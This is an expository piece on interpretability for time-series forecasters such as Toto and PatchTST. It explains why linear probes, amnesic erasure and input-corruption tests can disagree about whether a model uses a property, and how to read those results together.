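A forecaster's activations can contain a property that has no effect on its output. For example, a forecaster could copy the last 24 values into its activations but use only the last value as its forecast. The slope of the window is a weighted sum of those 24 values, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly. Shuffling the first 23 values changes the slope but not the forecast.

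Trained networks can behave similarly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small Transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket first. A probe could read how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true values on the harder versions of the task. Yet removing the activation directions that the probe used had no effect on the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing position to its matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

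The model may still have used the number of open brackets. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the readable directions help determine where attention goes. Removing the information after attention has used it would not change the answer.

Mavani and colleagues tried a similar intervention on Toto. They trained a probe to predict how bursty the next 64 readings would be, meaning how far the most extreme one would be from the recent median. They then mixed the activations of a very bursty series into those of a calm one, and compared this with mixing in those of a random series. The bursty series raised the probe's prediction more than the random one did in 66% of cases, but it produced the burstier forecast in only 39% to 48% of cases, depending on the strength of the mixture.

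These results don't establish that Toto doesn't use signs of coming bursts. The probe explained only 11% of the variance in burstiness, about as much as a probe given six summary statistics of the input, so the activations may have contained little information about burstiness to transfer. The researchers also measured burstiness from the median forecast. If a model predicts a spike but not its timing, the spike will widen the range of its forecasts without appearing in the median.

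### Properties that a linear probe misses

A low probe score doesn't show that a property is absent either. For example, no linear probe can read the variance of a stretch of values directly from those values, because reversing the sign of every value reverses any weighted sum of them but leaves the variance unchanged.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, found this pattern in PatchTST, which divides its look-back window into patches of 16 steps. They trained linear probes to read whether a patch rises or falls, and to place it in one of four equal groups by each of three other properties:

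- volatility, the variance of its values
- roughness, the average squared change from one step to the next
- spectral entropy, how evenly its power is spread over frequencies

At the model's input layer, the probes identified rising and falling patches with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy across eight datasets. For the other three properties, they scored only 28% to 55%, compared with 25% for guessing. The first full layer raised those scores by an average of 26.7 percentage points.

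When Kim and Kim used a small neural network as the probe, it already reached its best scores at the input layer, so the information was there before the model's first layer. That layer put the properties into a form that a linear probe can read, which matters for PatchTST because it makes its forecast with a linear final layer.

The choice of probe is therefore a compromise. A linear probe can miss a property that the model uses in nonlinear form, while a neural network probe can calculate the property even if the model doesn't. Researchers can run both and also train the neural network probe on the raw input as a baseline.

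Assumptions about time can also hide information. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a small number of active features, implicitly treat features at different positions as independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of a language model's activations. The activations' autocorrelation also changed with position in the text, while that of stationary surrogates stayed nearly constant.

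### Erasing a property from the activations

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to find out whether a model uses what a probe can read. The researcher erases the property from the activations, lets the model finish its calculation, and measures how much worse the output gets. If a probe reads the property along a direction w, the erased activations are:

h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w)

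Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions may contain the same information. The researcher trains a new probe on h′, erases the direction it finds, and repeats this until a probe does no better than guessing.

Repeating the erasure can remove other properties too. Suppose one activation records the level of a series and another records its trend. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first probe predicts the trend from the second activation, and erasing that direction leaves only the level. A new probe can still predict the trend from the level, with an R² of 0.64, so the next round erases the level. A forecaster that used only the level would now fail, although it never used the trend. Subtracting only the part of the level that correlates with the trend would instead preserve 36% of the level's variance.

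Erasing a property from the activations may raise the error just because the altered activations are unlike those in training, as with a corrupted input. The error can also stay low if later layers rebuild the property from nonlinear traces that the linear probes missed.

Kim and Kim ran into these problems when they erased volatility, roughness and spectral entropy from PatchTST's first layer. On three datasets, they removed between 33% and 94% of the 128 dimensions before the probes failed or the procedure reached its limit of 40 rounds. In principle, removing at most three dimensions is enough to erase the linear information about a four-class label.

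As a control, Kim and Kim erased the same number of dimensions using probes trained on random labels. On ETTm1, however, erasing roughness removed 55% of the activations' total squared size, while the control removed only 16%. They therefore divided each rise in error by the share removed, which assumes that damage grows in proportion to that share. The adjusted rise was larger than the control's in six of nine cases. The difference exceeded its standard deviation across trained models in only two of the nine, and those two differences had opposite signs. Kim and Kim rightly call the test inconclusive.

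### Decoding, accuracy and noise in one study

An earlier study, *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024), measured decoding, forecast error and sensitivity to noise in the same networks. It used the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three variables. Each network received noisy values of only one variable and predicted its next value. According to a theorem by Takens, enough past values of one variable can reveal the state of the whole system. The study therefore tested whether probes could read the two hidden variables from the networks' activations. These variables are a good choice for the probes because the current value of the observed variable doesn't determine them on its own.

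The comparison used a one-layer Transformer and a linear recurrent unit (a simple recurrent network), with about 25 copies of each trained at each of four sizes. The recurrent networks forecast slightly better at every size. Across the networks, forecast accuracy correlated with how well probes decoded the hidden variables (0.76 for nonlinear probes and 0.56 for linear ones). Some of this correlation may reflect a general difference between the two designs rather than a benefit of decoding itself. The recurrent networks also had better probe scores before any training, so their design accounts for part of what the probes could decode.

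The recurrent networks' error also grew by a larger percentage when the noise variance rose from 0 to 0.1. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that these networks fold the system's states into too few dimensions, which makes them more sensitive to noise. A simpler explanation is that the networks started with a lower error, so the same absolute rise was a larger percentage.

The study isn't a pure test of input corruption, because the researchers trained separate networks at each noise level.

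### Reading the two tests together

A probe and a corruption test can agree or disagree about a property, such as the daily cycle, and each combination leaves several explanations open:

| | Corruption raises the error clearly | Corruption barely raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe can read the property | The model uses the property, or it holds the property without using it and a side effect of the corruption raised the error | The model holds the property without using it, or it uses the property but the corruption was too mild or another input made up for the loss |
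| Linear probe can't read the property | The model uses the property in nonlinear form or in another layer, or a side effect raised the error | The model neither holds nor uses the property, or both tests were too weak to detect it |

If a probe detects the property but corrupting the input barely raises the error, the researcher can corrupt the other inputs as well. If the probe fails but the error rises, it makes sense to try other layers and a nonlinear probe first.

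#### One model through both tests

The table applies only if both tests concern the same property. Kim and Kim's results for PatchTST on ETTm2, another dataset of electrical transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, show how easily the tests can concern different properties. The first layer raised the linear probes' average accuracy on volatility, roughness and spectral entropy by about 43 points, to at least 70%. Kim and Kim also cut the input windows into chunks of 16 steps and shuffled them, which raised the MSE by 0.100 on a sample of 100 test windows. That is a large rise for a model whose MSE on the whole test set is 0.164.

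These results belong in the top left cell, but the probes didn't measure the order of the chunks. The rise in error is better evidence that the model uses this order than that it forecasts from volatility and roughness, because moving a chunk doesn't change the volatility or roughness of the values inside it. (Patches that overlap two chunks do change.)

Ablation supports this reading. In PatchTST, only the attention layers combine information from different patches before the final layer. In the first layer, attention added only 0.2 points to the probes' accuracy. But setting the attention output to zero throughout the trained model raised its error by 11.4%, so the model seems to rely on something from attention that the probes did not detect. Some of that rise may have occurred because the other layers received unfamiliar input. A version that Kim and Kim trained without attention had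 an error only 0.6% higher than the original's.

The probe scores also don't predict how much the shuffle will increase the model's error. On ETTh1, the first layer improved the probes' accuracy by less than 4 points, but shuffling the chunks raised the MSE by 0.637. Across all eight datasets, the rise in MSE has a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the accuracy gained in the first layer's feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately.

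A better-matched corruption would change the values within each patch, which is simple in the version of PatchTST that Kim and Kim trained with non-overlapping patches. Shuffling the steps inside each patch would change its roughness and spectral entropy but keep its volatility. It would also destroy the patch's trend, so a researcher should run a second test that reverses each patch. Reversal turns a rise into a fall but preserves volatility, roughness and spectral entropy, so none of those three could explain an increase in error.
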